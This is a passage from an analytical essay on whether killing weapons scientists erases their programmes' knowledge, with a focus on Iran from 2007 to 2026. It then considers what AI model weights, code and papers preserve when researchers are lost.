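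These studies also follow the loss of one person at a time, so they probably understate the harm from an attack that kills several members of the same team on the same night. A team that loses one member can ask the others what that person was working on. After such an attack, the people who could have filled in for each other are all gone.

### Newcomers

An expert's death can also lead outsiders to contribute more to a field. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied whole fields after an eminent life scientist died early. The scientist's collaborators published less in the field, as the earlier study would predict, but people who had never worked with the scientist published markedly more.

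An earlier version of the paper, covering 452 deaths, found an average rise of 8.6 per cent. Azoulay and colleagues found that many of the new papers came from people who had not previously worked in the field, and that an unusually high share became highly cited. The newcomers drew on different literature from the scientists already in the field. Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge an established leader who was still alive. They were also less likely to enter a field where the remaining scientists were hostile to outside ideas.

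This is direct evidence against the fourth premise, because it shows that fields can recruit from outside. It applies less well to weapons programmes, because biologists choose their own subjects and can read in journals most of what the dead scientist knew. An outsider cannot decide to join a secret programme, or even find out what problems it is working on. Its managers would have to find suitable people, check their loyalty and persuade them to accept the danger.

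The newcomers also changed the direction of the research. A field that flourishes under new people may have dropped the old techniques, so its success does not prove that every skill survived. Losing a technique may not matter to a government that wants a particular result, as long as the new people can produce that result by a different method.

### How quickly survivors could replace the dead

A simple calculation shows why the number of survivors matters so much. The figures in it are invented for illustration. Suppose that a programme needs 80 experts, and that each expert trains two more every five years. The number of experts then triples every five years, and S survivors will have become 80 after

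5 × ln(80 / S) / ln 3 years.

The programme recovers in about 3 years with 40 survivors, about 9.5 years with 10, and about 20 years with one. These figures assume that trainees finish at a steady rate. If they all finished together at the end of each five-year course, recovery would take 5, 10 and 20 years.

Each further halving of the number of survivors adds about three years of delay. An attacker who kills 40 of the 80 experts gains three years, and killing 30 of the remaining 40 gains about six more. The longest delays come from killing the last few experts, who are likely to be the hardest to find. Removing most of the experts would therefore not be enough, which is why the second premise of the erasure argument is that an attacker could remove nearly all of them.

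If training each pair took ten years instead of five, as the American estimates for weapons designers might suggest, every figure would double. Few programmes, however, have to rely entirely on their survivors. The table shows how the answer changes if two fully qualified experts join from outside each year, or if a tenth of the experts leave each year out of fear or for better offers abroad.

| Survivors | Years to reach 80 experts | With two outside recruits a year | With a tenth leaving each year |
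|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 6.1 |
| 10 | 9.5 | 7.0 | 18 |
| 1 | 20 | 9.9 | 38 |
| 0 | no recovery | 10.4 | no recovery |

Outside recruits make little difference when 40 experts survive, but they halve the delay when only one does. With a steady supply of recruits, a programme that has lost all its experts takes only about six months longer to recover than one with a single survivor. The Inughuit had neither surviving experts nor outside recruits for 40 years, until migrants arrived from Baffin Island.

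At these rates of training, the group grows by about 25 per cent a year, but it would stop growing if a fifth of its members left each year. Ganguli and Waldinger report that scientists who emigrate tend to draw their colleagues after them, and that relatively few return. After the Soviet Union collapsed, thousands of its scientists moved abroad, and many others left research because they were badly paid and lacked materials. The students who stayed had fewer people to learn from. An attacker who frightens experts into leaving might therefore delay a programme more than the deaths alone would, and states that attack scientists have sometimes counted on this.

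The calculation can also be much too optimistic. If a department of 80 lost 10 per cent of its scientists, the formula would predict a full recovery in about six months. The German departments that Waldinger studied had not recovered after fifty years. This is partly because he measured their research output against that of other departments, while the formula includes only the number of experts, so a new expert counts the same as the one who died. A university can fill a vacancy quickly and still wait decades for someone as good as the person who left. A programme that only has to repeat an established procedure may not need anyone that good.

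Teaching takes experts away from their usual work, so a lone survivor with two trainees might have to choose between passing on the skill and using it. If that survivor had always done one narrow part of the job, the trainees would learn only that part. The formula treats experts as interchangeable, but a programme with 40 survivors could still be stuck if everyone who understood one essential step had died.

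For a programme that still has its documents, though, the estimate of 20 years to recover from a single survivor is probably too long. The Soviet Union had detailed plans but no experienced designer, and it built its copy of the American bomb in four years. Adding one survivor should not make a capable team with the plans slower. If nobody survives, the formula no longer applies, because it multiplies the number of survivors. Recovery then takes as long as relearning the work from records, machines and products, or reinventing it if those are gone too.

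## Killing scientists to stop weapons programmes

Epidemics, purges and accidents show what a group loses when its experts die or are removed, but they weren't intended to stop a particular piece of work. Governments that attack weapons scientists choose their victims and can attack the successors too, which should do more harm than an accident would. They also tend to bomb, sabotage or sanction the same programme, which makes it hard to tell how much harm the killings did.

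Jordan and Whitlark's dataset is the broadest record of scientist targeting, with nearly 100 cases across nine national programmes. Their article on Georgia Tech's website describes how Allied and Soviet forces raced to capture German scientists during the Second World War, both to keep Hitler from getting a bomb and to use their knowledge. The United States and Israel have allegedly made the most attacks, and Britain and the Soviet Union have made others. Since 1950 the victims have most often worked for Egypt, Iraq or Iran.

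Jordan and Whitlark conclude that removing experts may delay a nuclear programme but is unlikely to end it, and may make the government want the weapon more. Their article does not describe what happened to each of the nine programmes, and the cases vary widely, from threats to killings.

A supporter of the practice could draw the opposite conclusion from the same list, because Egypt, Iraq and Iran are not known to have built a nuclear weapon. Whether attacks on scientists are the reason depends on what else was holding these countries back.

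### Egypt and Iraq

In the early 1960s Egypt hired West German engineers to build rockets that could reach Israel. Israeli agents threatened the engineers, attacked some of them and killed several Egyptian workers at a rocket factory. Most of the Germans had left by the mid-1960s, and the rockets never became a usable weapon. But West Germany had also encouraged the engineers to come home by helping them find jobs, Egypt was spending heavily on a war in Yemen, and the rockets never had a working guidance system.

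This is probably the most successful case of scientist targeting, and it depended on the experts being unusually free to leave. They were foreigners working for money, with a safe and prosperous country to return to. States that build nuclear weapons have mostly relied on their own citizens, as Carrigan found, and those people cannot leave so easily.

Iraq bought a research reactor from France in the 1970s. In 1980 unknown attackers murdered an Egyptian physicist working for the Iraqi programme. That year, according to Jordan and Whitlark, Israel's intelligence service allegedly attacked the home and firm of an Italian engineer as a warning to other Europeans. The reactor project continued, and Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor in June 1981, so Israel evidently did not think attacking people had been enough. Iraq then began a much larger secret programme to enrich uranium, which ended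 only with the Gulf War of 1991 and the inspections that followed.

### Iran from 2007 to 2020

The first suspected killing of an Iranian nuclear scientist was in 2007, when a physicist at the Isfahan uranium plant died in unexplained circumstances. Between 2010 and 2012, attackers killed four more scientists and wounded a fifth. Most outside accounts attribute these attacks to Israel. The defence analyst Dino Garner does too in the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *We'll Go No More Enriching*, and he judges that they disrupted the programme without crippling it.

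Iran's uranium enrichment continued to grow. The country had fewer than 9,000 centrifuges installed at the start of 2010 and about 19,000 in late 2013. During those years it also began enriching uranium to 20 per cent and opened a second enrichment plant, built inside a mountain. The expansion stopped when Iran accepted limits in an interim agreement in November 2013, followed by a full agreement in 2015.

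In November 2020 attackers killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, who had run the Amad Plan, Iran's nuclear weapons programme until 2003, and then led SPND, the defence ministry organisation that succeeded it. Parliament then passed a law that, as Agahi describes it, required the government to enrich uranium to 20 per cent, use more advanced centrifuges and allow less international monitoring unless sanctions were lifted. Iran had been enriching to less than 5 per cent. It reached 20 per cent in January 2021 and 60 per cent in April. Davenport (2025) reports in *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program* that by May 2025 Iran had produced more than 400 kilograms of 60 per cent uranium, enough for about ten bombs after further enrichment.

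Iran had other reasons for this expansion. The United States had abandoned the 2015 agreement and reimposed sanctions two years before the killing, and Iran announced enrichment to 60 per cent just after sabotage at its main enrichment plant.

The growth of Iran's uranium enrichment is weak evidence about the skills that the attackers wanted to remove, although critics often cite it as proof that killing scientists failed. Enrichment depends on centrifuges and the people who make and run them, whereas Fakhrizadeh's organisation worked on turning enriched uranium into a weapon. That work is secret, and nobody can measure it by weight as they can a uranium stockpile. Iran could have multiplied its stock of uranium while falling behind in weapon design.

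The absence of an Iranian bomb is equally weak evidence that the killings worked. In June 2025 the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, said that the agency had no proof of a systematic Iranian effort to build one. If the government has not ordered the programme to finish a bomb, Iran would lack one even if the scientists were still alive.

### How many scientists died

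Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, starting a twelve-day war. Frontline's *Strike on Iran* (2026), a documentary made with the *Washington Post* and other investigators, reports that nine people whom Israel considered essential to the nuclear programme died within the first hours. Other totals for the war range from 11 to about 20.

The Institute for Science and International Security explains most of the difference. The Israeli military named eleven senior scientists, and the Institute found that all of them had worked for SPND or had ties to it. Iranian media named another eight people, for whom the Institute found no such link. These eight include an antenna specialist, an AI researcher who may have died only because a nearby building exploded, and a chemical engineer married to one of the eleven.

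In July 2026 Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said that Israel had killed 20 Iranian nuclear experts over the past year, according to *以总理称杀死伊朗20名核专家* (2026), a report by the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV. He gave no list, but he was presumably counting the deaths of June 2025, slightly more than a year earlier.

| Period | Count | Who made it | Who it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before June 2025 | 6 | Institute for Science and International Security | Scientists associated with the weapons programme |
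| 2007 to June 2025 | 10 | Jordan and Whitlark | Scientists involved in the nuclear programme as a whole |
| June 2025 | 11 | Israeli military (official claim) | Senior scientists, listed by name |
| June 2025 | At least 14 | Jordan and Whitlark | Nuclear scientists believed dead while the war was still fresh |
| June 2025 | 19 | Institute for Science and International Security | The eleven, and eight others named in Iranian media |
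| "Past year", to July 2026 | 20 | Netanyahu (official claim) | "Nuclear experts", without names |

The two earlier totals probably differ because one covers only the weapons programme and the other covers all nuclear work. Garner's figures also add up to six, with one death in 2007, four between 2010 and 2012, and one in 2020. Eleven is the most useful figure for June 2025 in judging whether Iran lost the ability to make a weapon, since nobody has shown that the other eight had anything to do with weapons.

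### Why 2025 may have been different

The Institute for Science and International Security accepts that Iran could manage its earlier losses in the long term. It thinks Iran may find it far harder to recover from the 2025 losses, partly because of who died. Nine of the eleven people killed had worked in the Amad Plan, and the Institute could identify six as senior managers at SPND.

Few people had experience of Amad because Iran had wound the plan down by early 2004. Someone who joined at 25 in its last full year would have been 47 in 2025, so hardly anyone younger can have worked on a full-scale Iranian weapons programme. In this respect, Iran was already some way into the kind of long halt that MacKenzie and Spinardi thought might uninvent the bomb. The people who remembered the work were ageing, and Israel killed several of the most senior at once.

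Management experience is hard to replace for the same reason. A student can learn nuclear physics at a university, but Amad was the only place in Iran where anyone could learn to run a project that combined all the specialities.

Israel also tried to prevent a recovery. It destroyed a copy of the programme's archive, threatened possible successors and offered rewards for information about secret nuclear work. The Institute points out that anyone who joined such a project would have to fear that a colleague was an informer. According to Al Majalla's *Can Israel kill Iran's nuclear know-how?*, Israel also struck two universities with close ties to the programme. Iran moved surviving scientists and their families to guarded homes and replaced those who taught at universities. This may have kept the scientists alive, but scientists in hiding cannot easily train students.

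How close Israel came to killing nearly all the essential experts depends on how many there were. An Israeli commander who helped plan the killings told Frontline that his side had studied about 100 scientists and chosen the most valuable. He called their deaths "a major setback" for the project, but this is an official claim from someone with an interest in the operation's success. Garner reports an Israeli intelligence estimate that possibly fewer than forty people had the combined knowledge needed to make a weapon, but later writes that "perhaps a dozen minds" held this knowledge.

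If there were forty such people and Israel killed eleven, 29 remained, and the replacement model in the previous section would put the delay at about a year and a half. If there were only twelve, Israel may have killed almost all of them, and the second premise of the erasure argument would be nearly true. Garner does not explain how the two figures fit together.

### What the dead had passed on

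The eleven men were 60 on average, which is why they had so much experience. But their age also means that Iran would soon have had to replace many of them anyway, and that they had been teaching for a long time. Ten of them had held university posts.

Those posts were partly meant to train successors. According to the Institute for Science and International Security, former Amad scientists built up subjects at universities so that secret projects could recruit from them when necessary. One of the eleven supervised dozens of master's and doctoral theses. An expert told a reporter on the Frontline investigation that Israel had probably chosen older scientists to destroy the programme's "brain trust". But the reporter also learned that Iran had been pushing people to study theoretical physics and nuclear work for a decade or more.

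The programme's leaders had also planned to keep written records. The Institute quotes minutes from 2003 in which a scientist whom Israel killed in 2025 told his colleagues to document everything they had done so far. Another, who died in the attacks of 2010, wanted to gather all the scientific records and keep the best staff. Al Majalla reports that Israeli agents took 110,000 documents from a Tehran warehouse in 2018. Iran still had another copy, which Israel found and destroyed in 2025. The minutes and the documents are hard to reconcile with Garner's statement that, as far as is known, none of the dead scientists' knowledge survived in written form.

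The Institute's own claim, that only a few people fully knew the latest work, is narrower and more plausible. Documents from 2003 would not contain that work, and a professor could not teach it in an open course. So although the students and the archive make recovery much easier, the loss is not trivial.

Iranian officials have described the loss as trivial. The head of the country's atomic energy organisation told Frontline that the killings had "zero impact" because the dead were university lecturers who did not work for him. Even if that is accurate, it does not show that weapons work was unaffected, since the Institute connects them to the defence ministry's organisation, not his. Another official said that hundreds of scientists could take their places. The president of Shahid Beheshti University, which lost five professors, gave the most believable of the three statements because he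 admitted a loss. He said that the deaths had left a gap that Iran could fill, but that doing so would take time.

Iran may also find help abroad. At least three of the eleven earned their doctorates in Russia. Al Majalla reports that scientists connected to SPND made at least two secret visits to Russian military research institutes in 2024 to look for technology useful in weapons research. It is uncertain whether Russia would replace what Iran has lost, but the contacts existed before the killings, so the surviving scientists have somewhere to ask for help.

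### Whether knowledge can be destroyed

Iranian officials and state media often say that force cannot destroy knowledge. Press TV's *Iran's nuclear industry will survive war and strikes* (2026) makes this argument about knowledge that has become part of the country's institutions. Ali Larijani, then Iran's security chief, told Frontline that if thieves steal a machine from its inventor, the inventor still knows how to make another. This analogy is a reasonable reply to the bombing of centrifuges, but it assumes that the inventor is still alive, so it is a poor reply to the killing of scientists.

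The Institute answers that knowledge can be "forgotten, lost, or suppressed". Much of the disagreement comes from using "knowledge" to mean several things. Thousands of people in Iran have studied nuclear physics, so Israel cannot remove it from the country. But if Israel kills the only person who remembers why a team rejected an earlier design, the team may repeat the mistake. Killings can also suppress knowledge without destroying it, if people who know how to do the work become too frightened to do it. This lasts only as long as the fear does, so it is closer to delay than to erasure.

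### The war of 2026 and the latest assessments

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. The supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, died in the first hour, and Larijani was among the leaders killed later, according to AFP's *The Iranian leaders killed in Israeli-US war* (2026). Garner reports that the head of SPND also died. SPND had evidently replaced Fakhrizadeh after his death in 2020, though not necessarily with someone as capable. In June, Washington and Tehran announced a deal to halt the war, but in September Al-Monitor's *Could Iran's nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026) described the war as entering its seventh month.

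According to most assessments since then, Iran's expertise survived. At the July conference that Ynetnews reported on, the former Israeli security official Avner Vilan said Iran still had the necessary expertise, some working centrifuges and about 450 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. In August Ellie Geranmayeh of the European Council on Foreign Relations said "the capability is largely still there", quoted in Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026).

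Ephraim Asculai, who worked for Israel's Atomic Energy Commission for more than forty years, went further in November. He told Cohen (2026), in *The threat from Isfahan*, that Iran had "all the personnel required and all the knowledge", and most or all of the equipment. He was not certain the military damage would delay the programme by more than another two or three years. Israeli experts have less reason than Iranian officials to exaggerate Iran's resilience, but a warning that the danger remains can serve as an argument for more strikes.

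Garner takes the opposite view of the experts' importance and expects recovery to take years. But he accepts that Iran can rebuild with enough time and outside help, and he worries that it might settle for a cruder weapon, which the loss of experts would affect least. Al Majalla likewise describes a real setback, measured in years, but not a complete break with the programme's past. Even those who rate the killings as most effective do not claim that they erased Iran's capability, so the serious disagreement is about the length of the delay and the quality of what Iran could build.

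Nobody outside Iran can check these judgements. The IAEA has not visited the bombed sites since June 2025, and in November 2026 it told its members that it did not know the exact location of an enrichment plant that Iran had declared at Isfahan, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). At the agency's board the following week, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling", according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026). Inspectors with access can count centrifuges, but they would find it much harder to establish whether a new team knows what the old one knew.

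### Separating the killings from everything else

To measure the effect of the killings, one would need to know when Iran would have built a weapon if the scientists had lived. There is no such date, because Iran had apparently not decided to build one. The effect of the killings is also hard to separate from that of other measures. During the killings of 2010 to 2012, Iran was recovering from Stuxnet, an American and Israeli computer attack that destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges, and sanctions were tightening.

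In 2025 and 2026 the bombing was far heavier. Lamson (2026), in *Iran Faces Severe Challenges to Rebuild Missile and Drone Production*, reports that the targets since 2024 include more than 40 ballistic missile industry sites, as well as universities and factories that made steel, aluminium and carbon fibre. A young engineer who might have replaced a dead scientist may now have no laboratory to work in. If the project stalls, an outsider cannot tell whether the cause is the scientist's death or the loss of the laboratory.

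Official estimates of the damage in June 2025 do not isolate the effect of losing the scientists. They concern mainly the facilities, and they disagree widely. According to Davenport, a leaked American intelligence assessment put the setback at perhaps a few months, while the Pentagon later said one to two years. Israel's Atomic Energy Commission said many years.

A simple calculation shows why the separate effects matter. Suppose that the bombing costs a programme b years and that the loss of its experts would cost d years on its own. If the programme can train new people while it rebuilds, the longer of the two delays decides when it is ready, and the killings add only

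max(0, d − b) years.

If the experts can be replaced while the equipment is being rebuilt, the killings add delay only when replacement takes longer than rebuilding. They add nothing if rebuilding takes three years and replacement takes two, but they add three years if rebuilding takes one and replacement takes four. If recruits can learn only on the rebuilt equipment, the killings add the full time needed to replace the experts. Heavy bombing could therefore make the killings almost irrelevant or leave their effect undiminished, depending on whether recruits can learn before the equipment is rebuilt.

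Political choices also make it harder to tell whether a programme has lost expertise. Between the two wars Iran rebuilt the missile factories that Israel had hit, but Frontline's team found no large-scale reconstruction at the main nuclear sites and no sign that anyone had tried to recover the buried uranium. The nuclear programme may have lost the people it needed, but it is at least as likely that Iran expected any visible nuclear work to attract more bombs, or that it wanted missiles first.

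Israeli officials have given accounts that are hard to reconcile. The commander who helped to plan the killings called them a major setback. But in March 2026, nine months later, Israel's ambassador to the United Nations told Frontline that Iran had been very close to being able to mount a nuclear weapon on a missile. He would not say whether Iran had needed two weeks or two months for the final assembly. If he was right, the killings had delayed Iran very little. Each man was defending a different operation, and American intelligence officials did not publicly support the ambassador's claim.

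### Fear and defiance

The fifth premise of the erasure argument is that an attack does not make the survivors try harder. Israel's threats may have deterred individual scientists, who decide whether to accept the danger, while anger in Iran may also have made the government want the weapon more. The government can offer reluctant recruits money or bodyguards, or order them to work.

Iran moved scientists into guarded homes, which suggests that the threats were credible. Some students will probably avoid a subject that might get them and their families killed. But Fereydoun Abbasi-Davani, the one scientist whose later career is well known, was not deterred. He survived an attack in 2010, became head of the atomic energy organisation the next year, and later said on television that he would work on nuclear weapons if asked. Israel killed him in 2025. He had been a member of the Revolutionary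 Guards since his youth, so his case is weak evidence of how a graduate who could choose a safe career in software would react.

The Iranian state presents the dead as examples to follow. Thousands attended the funerals in 2025, and Press TV's *National Elites Day* (2026) honoured the scientists killed in both wars as martyrs. Such ceremonies show what the government wants young Iranians to feel, but not how many of them apply for the jobs.

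The government's response is better documented. Davenport reports that in the summer of 2025 Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA until it received assurances about the safety of its nuclear sites and scientists. The law's explicit mention of scientists shows that the attacks on them were part of the grievance. Sima Shine, a former head of research at Israel's intelligence service, said at the July conference that the dominant voices in Iran now call nuclear weapons a necessity, but that Iran might still not choose to build them.

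Danny Citrinowicz, another former Israeli intelligence officer at the same conference, doubted that the strikes had fundamentally changed Iran's motivation. He thought its leaders already understood that a nuclear weapon would be their best protection against attack. If their views have hardened, the killing of scientists is only one possible cause, because two bombing campaigns and the death of the supreme leader would have strengthened the case for a deterrent even without the killings.

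The fifth premise is therefore doubtful, though not clearly false. The political reaction has gone against the attackers, but it has not yet led to any known decision to build a bomb, and fear may still be keeping some people away from the work. The killings also face legal and moral objections, because many people regard scientists as civilians, the 2025 strikes also killed relatives and neighbours, and other states could cite the precedent.

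Governments have sometimes removed experts from weapons work without giving anyone a reason for revenge. West Germany drew rocket engineers away from Egypt by helping them find jobs. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States and its partners paid for civilian research by former weapons scientists, so that poverty would not tempt them to sell their skills abroad. As Agahi points out, nobody expected those scientists to forget what they knew. Such offers are harder to make to scientists whose government still wants their work and controls whether they may leave.

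## What AI model weights, code and papers preserve

A weapons programme that has lost its designers still needs skilled people every time it builds something. An AI developer that lost its researchers could keep running the models they had already trained, because a file of numbers stores each model's capabilities and a technician can copy it. It would be more likely to have trouble making the next model.

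### How a file of numbers can hold a skill

Imagine a car dealer who wants to price used cars by age. She writes the formula

price = w₀ + w₁ × age

and tries different values of w₀ and w₁ until the formula fits her past sales as closely as possible. She settles on w₀ = £20,000 and w₁ = −£1,500, so a four-year-old car comes out at £14,000. These two numbers are the weights, and finding them is the training. Anyone who copies the formula and the weights can price cars as well as the dealer does, without seeing her sales records or knowing how she found the numbers.

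A large language model works on the same principle but has billions of weights. Its formula takes in a passage of text and gives a probability for each word that might come next. Training changes the weights a little at a time to make the words that actually came next in a huge collection of text more probable. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) explains that the weights determine how the finished model processes whatever a user types. The model does not look up rules in a database.

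Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 27 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up 54 gigabytes and fit on an ordinary memory stick. Each copy is exact, whereas an apprentice needs years to acquire an imperfect version of a master's skill.

The engineers who trained a model do not also have its abilities in their heads. The dealer can explain what her two weights mean, but nobody can read billions of weights that way, and the engineers mostly cannot say which ones let the model translate Finnish. If they died, it would translate Finnish as well as before. The first premise of the erasure argument, that the knowledge exists only in people, is therefore false for what a trained model can do, though it may still be true for part of what its makers know about training.

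### Four abilities

Having a model can mean being able to run it, adapt it, train an equal or train a better one. The dealer's successor can run her model by using her weights to price a car. With fifty sales from a neighbouring town, he can adapt it by adjusting the weights to suit prices there. If he has lost the weights, he needs her sales records, or similar ones, and a method of fitting the formula to train an equal. To train a better model, he has to realise that mileage matters too, which he can't learn from the old weights.

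| Ability | What it needs beyond the weights | What the deaths of the original researchers would remove |
|---|---|---|
| Running the model | Matching code, suitable chips, electricity, technicians | Very little |
| Adapting it | The same, plus training code, new examples or a way to score answers, and usually more chips | Familiarity with the model's quirks |
| Training an equal from scratch | Data and the rules for cleaning it, full training code and settings, a very large number of chips, records of failed runs, judgement about when a run is going wrong | Whatever they had not recorded or taught |
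| Training a better one | All of the above, plus new ideas and judgement about which of them deserve a large run | The same, plus the ideas they would have had |

Running a model requires code because the weights do not specify the calculations that use them. Free software can run the well-known open-weight models. A secret model with an unusual design needs its own program, but a developer would normally store that with the weights. Hardware can be a bigger obstacle. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has five trillion weights. At two bytes each, just holding them in memory would take about 70 of Nvidia's H200 chips.

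A model that nobody updates also gradually goes out of date. It can still do everything it did when it was new, but it has no information about later events or newer software.

Outsiders can adapt a model without its makers' help, as Falck and colleagues showed with Qwen3.6-27B. They left the original weights unchanged and trained a small correction to each block of them. For example, a block of 5,000 by 5,000 has 25 million weights. Its correction is the product of two thin blocks, 5,000 by 128 and 128 by 5,000, which have 1.28 million numbers in total, so the team trained only about 5 per cent as many numbers. With this training, the model went from being the weakest agent they tested at replicating research to the strongest on average, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

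The retrained model, Faraday, did this by directing a coding agent that ran on GPT-5.5, a service OpenAI could withdraw. People can adapt a model without depending on its makers, but they may still depend on another company.

Changing what a model does can take even less. In *Large language models eroding science understanding*, Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) left the weights of GPT-5.1 unchanged, but gave it ten papers from viXra, a repository for physics outside the mainstream, and told it to treat them as authoritative. Choosing the papers took about ten hours for each subject. They then asked whether the fine structure constant, which measures the strength of the electromagnetic force, can be derived from the best way of packing objects together. The version given the papers said yes, and two physicists each scored its answer 0 out of 10. The ordinary version said there was no theoretical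 basis for this, and the physicists scored its answer 7 and 8.

Collins and colleagues meant this as a warning about misuse. It also shows that someone can redirect a finished model with little of its makers' skill. It is weaker evidence that models cannot recognise fringe science, because the altered version was following instructions and the ordinary version gave the mainstream answer.

### Training an equal, and training a better one

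Someone who has a model's weights rarely needs to train another model of equal ability. The engineers at Y-12 had to relearn how to make Fogbank because every refurbished warhead needed more of it, but a developer that wants another copy of its model can copy the file. Only a rival without the weights, or a developer that has lost every copy, has to train an equivalent model from scratch.

If the weights survive, they help with retraining. Engineers can use them to find the model's size and layout, test each new attempt against the old model, and generate training examples for a new one. But the weights do not show how the developer chose and cleaned its data, just as a sample of Fogbank did not reveal the impurity that made it work.

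Weights, code and papers also leave out the failures. During a long training run, the model's errors can suddenly increase, and engineers have to decide whether to go back to an earlier point, skip some data or change a setting. The final code preserves the settings that worked but may not record the ones that ruined earlier runs, so a new team adapting it to different chips could repeat an old mistake. A log of failed runs would prevent some of this if the original team had kept one and the survivors knew where to find it.

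Training a better model depends most on judgement. Researchers try ideas on small models and can test only a few of them on large ones, so they have to guess which small-scale successes will hold up. Old records help less with this because they don't cover new ideas.

A file can preserve a correct result even when nobody is ready to build on it. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues, 2026) describes a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known problem in algebra, that came from an AI model in July 2026. Anyone with the right training can check it with a short calculation. But the mathematician Terence Tao has observed that AI-generated results often lead to fewer talks, seminars and collaborations than human ones, because the people who prompted the model cannot answer questions about them.

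### Weights as a packaged skill

Collins calls a skill "turnkey" once someone has built it into a machine, such as the machines that copy DNA. Model weights are in some ways a purer example, because a developer whose server fails can load them onto another, while a laboratory whose DNA-copying machine breaks down needs a manufacturer that still knows how to build it.

An engineer who automates a laboratory procedure has usually worked out which steps matter, whereas the people who train a language model do not work out the steps of translation or programming. They build a process that finds suitable weights, and the finished model may have a skill that none of them ever had.

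Putting a skill into an AI model can weaken it in the people who use the model. Chuma and colleagues cite a 2025 study of experienced doctors who had used AI for a few months to help find growths in the bowel. When the doctors then worked without it, they found fewer growths than they had before they started using it. Relying on models in this way makes an organisation less vulnerable to the deaths of its experts but more vulnerable to computer failure.

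### Whether models have tacit knowledge

If a model can learn skills that its makers never wrote down, its weights might preserve some of the knowledge that would otherwise be lost when they die. Whether a model can learn such skills depends partly on what "tacit knowledge" means.

Budding takes her definition of tacit knowledge from the philosopher Martin Davies. In his sense, a system has tacit knowledge of a rule only if something inside it corresponds to the rule and produces the behaviour, even though nobody wrote the rule down. A program has explicit knowledge, by contrast, if it looks up a stored statement such as "Paris is the capital of France". Behaving as if it followed a rule isn't enough for a system to have tacit knowledge, because the same behaviour can fit more than one rule. For example, the answers of a network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs might fit the rule that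 cats have pointed ears and the rule that cats have slit pupils equally well.

Davies set three conditions for tacit knowledge. Roughly, an observer must be able to say what the internal states represent, the states must have a structure that governs their effects, and the same internal cause must lie behind every case a rule covers. He thought neural networks could not meet these conditions. Budding argues that language models can, and that preliminary evidence suggests some do.

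Part of her evidence comes from experiments in which researchers edited a model's weights. They found where the model represented the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris and changed the city to Berlin. The model then wrote that someone walking to the tower would pass the Brandenburg Gate. Since one edit also changed answers that the researchers had not targeted, a single structure seems to have caused all of them. Davies's third condition requires this kind of systematic cause.

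Collins has a different kind of tacit knowledge in mind. *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) revisits an occasion when Collins sent a few gravitational-wave physicists a paper attacking the standard type of detector. Its author was a physics professor who, one reader said, "knows how to write a scientific paper", but the physicists decided not to study it further. Collins used their answers and his own knowledge of the field to list eight reasons. Some were plain facts, such as never having heard of the journal, while others were harder to define, such as the paper's style or the sense that attacks on relativity were past their "sell-by date".

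Collins and Thorne argue that scientists learn to make such judgements by talking to one another for years in small groups that outsiders cannot join. Language models learn mainly from text, so they should do best on questions that people have already settled in writing and worst at the frontier of research, where little has been written.

To test this, Collins and Thorne adapted the Monty Hall problem. A contestant chooses one of three boxes, one containing a car and the other two containing goats. The host opens another box, reveals a goat and offers a swap, which raises the contestant's chance of winning the car from one third to two thirds. Collins and Thorne set the game after an apocalypse and put it to 20 models in April 2025. All 20 recommended swapping. The ten people whose answers they counted all considered that a survivor might prefer the goat.

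The contrast is less clear than it looks. Collins and Thorne left out four other people who replied, two of them because they gave no reason for their answers. Those two may not have thought about the value of a goat either. The models are also more than a year and a half old, and Collins and Thorne expected newer ones to pass once people had discussed the puzzle in print.

Collins and Thorne also claim, too strongly, that language models fail whenever a new kind of question is missing from the written record. Chuma and colleagues report that AlphaProof Nexus, a system in which language models write proofs and a program checks each step, proved 9 of 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Collins and Thorne expect machines to contribute to research with fixed rules, and mathematics with an automatic checker comes close to fitting that description. AI research fits it only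 partly. Anyone can compare the scores from a finished training run, but there is no automatic check on which run is worth paying for.

The claim about conversation is more convincing. For months, a laboratory's members may share their newest opinions about what works only in conversation, and a model trained before those conversations cannot contain them. Collins and Thorne accept that a model able to handle speech might one day join such a group and learn from it, as Collins did over 45 years among gravitational-wave physicists. Like Collins, it would still lack the general training in physics that the others had before they joined.

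Budding could be right, and so could Collins and Thorne, because she asks what is inside the model and they ask where a community's judgement comes from. Weights may hold much skill that nobody has put into words and still lack the latest judgement of the laboratory that trained them. If some of the laboratory's members died, only the judgement that the survivors had not heard would be lost.

### Rebuilding research from papers

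Experiments with AI agents have begun to measure how much a research paper leaves out. In an early benchmark, OpenAI's PaperBench (2025), an agent receives a published AI paper and tries to replicate the work, and a judge grades the result. Two studies from 2026 look more closely at what papers omit.

In *What Papers Don't Tell You*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sort the details that papers omit into Collins's relational, somatic and collective types by what an agent needs to do to recover them. A detail is relational if the agent can recover it by reading the code of papers that the original cites. It is somatic if the agent has to run its own program and see what goes wrong, and collective if the agent has to compare many projects in the field to learn their common habits.

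They built a system with a separate stage for each type and tested it on 40 recent papers about recommendation systems, time series and graph learning. All the competing systems used the same underlying model, Claude Opus 4.5. The main measure was the gap between the performance of the original authors' code, P, and that of the rebuilt code, Q:

gap = |P − Q| / max(P, Q)

If the original scores 0.80 and the copy 0.72, the gap is 10 per cent. Code that does not run has a gap of 100 per cent.

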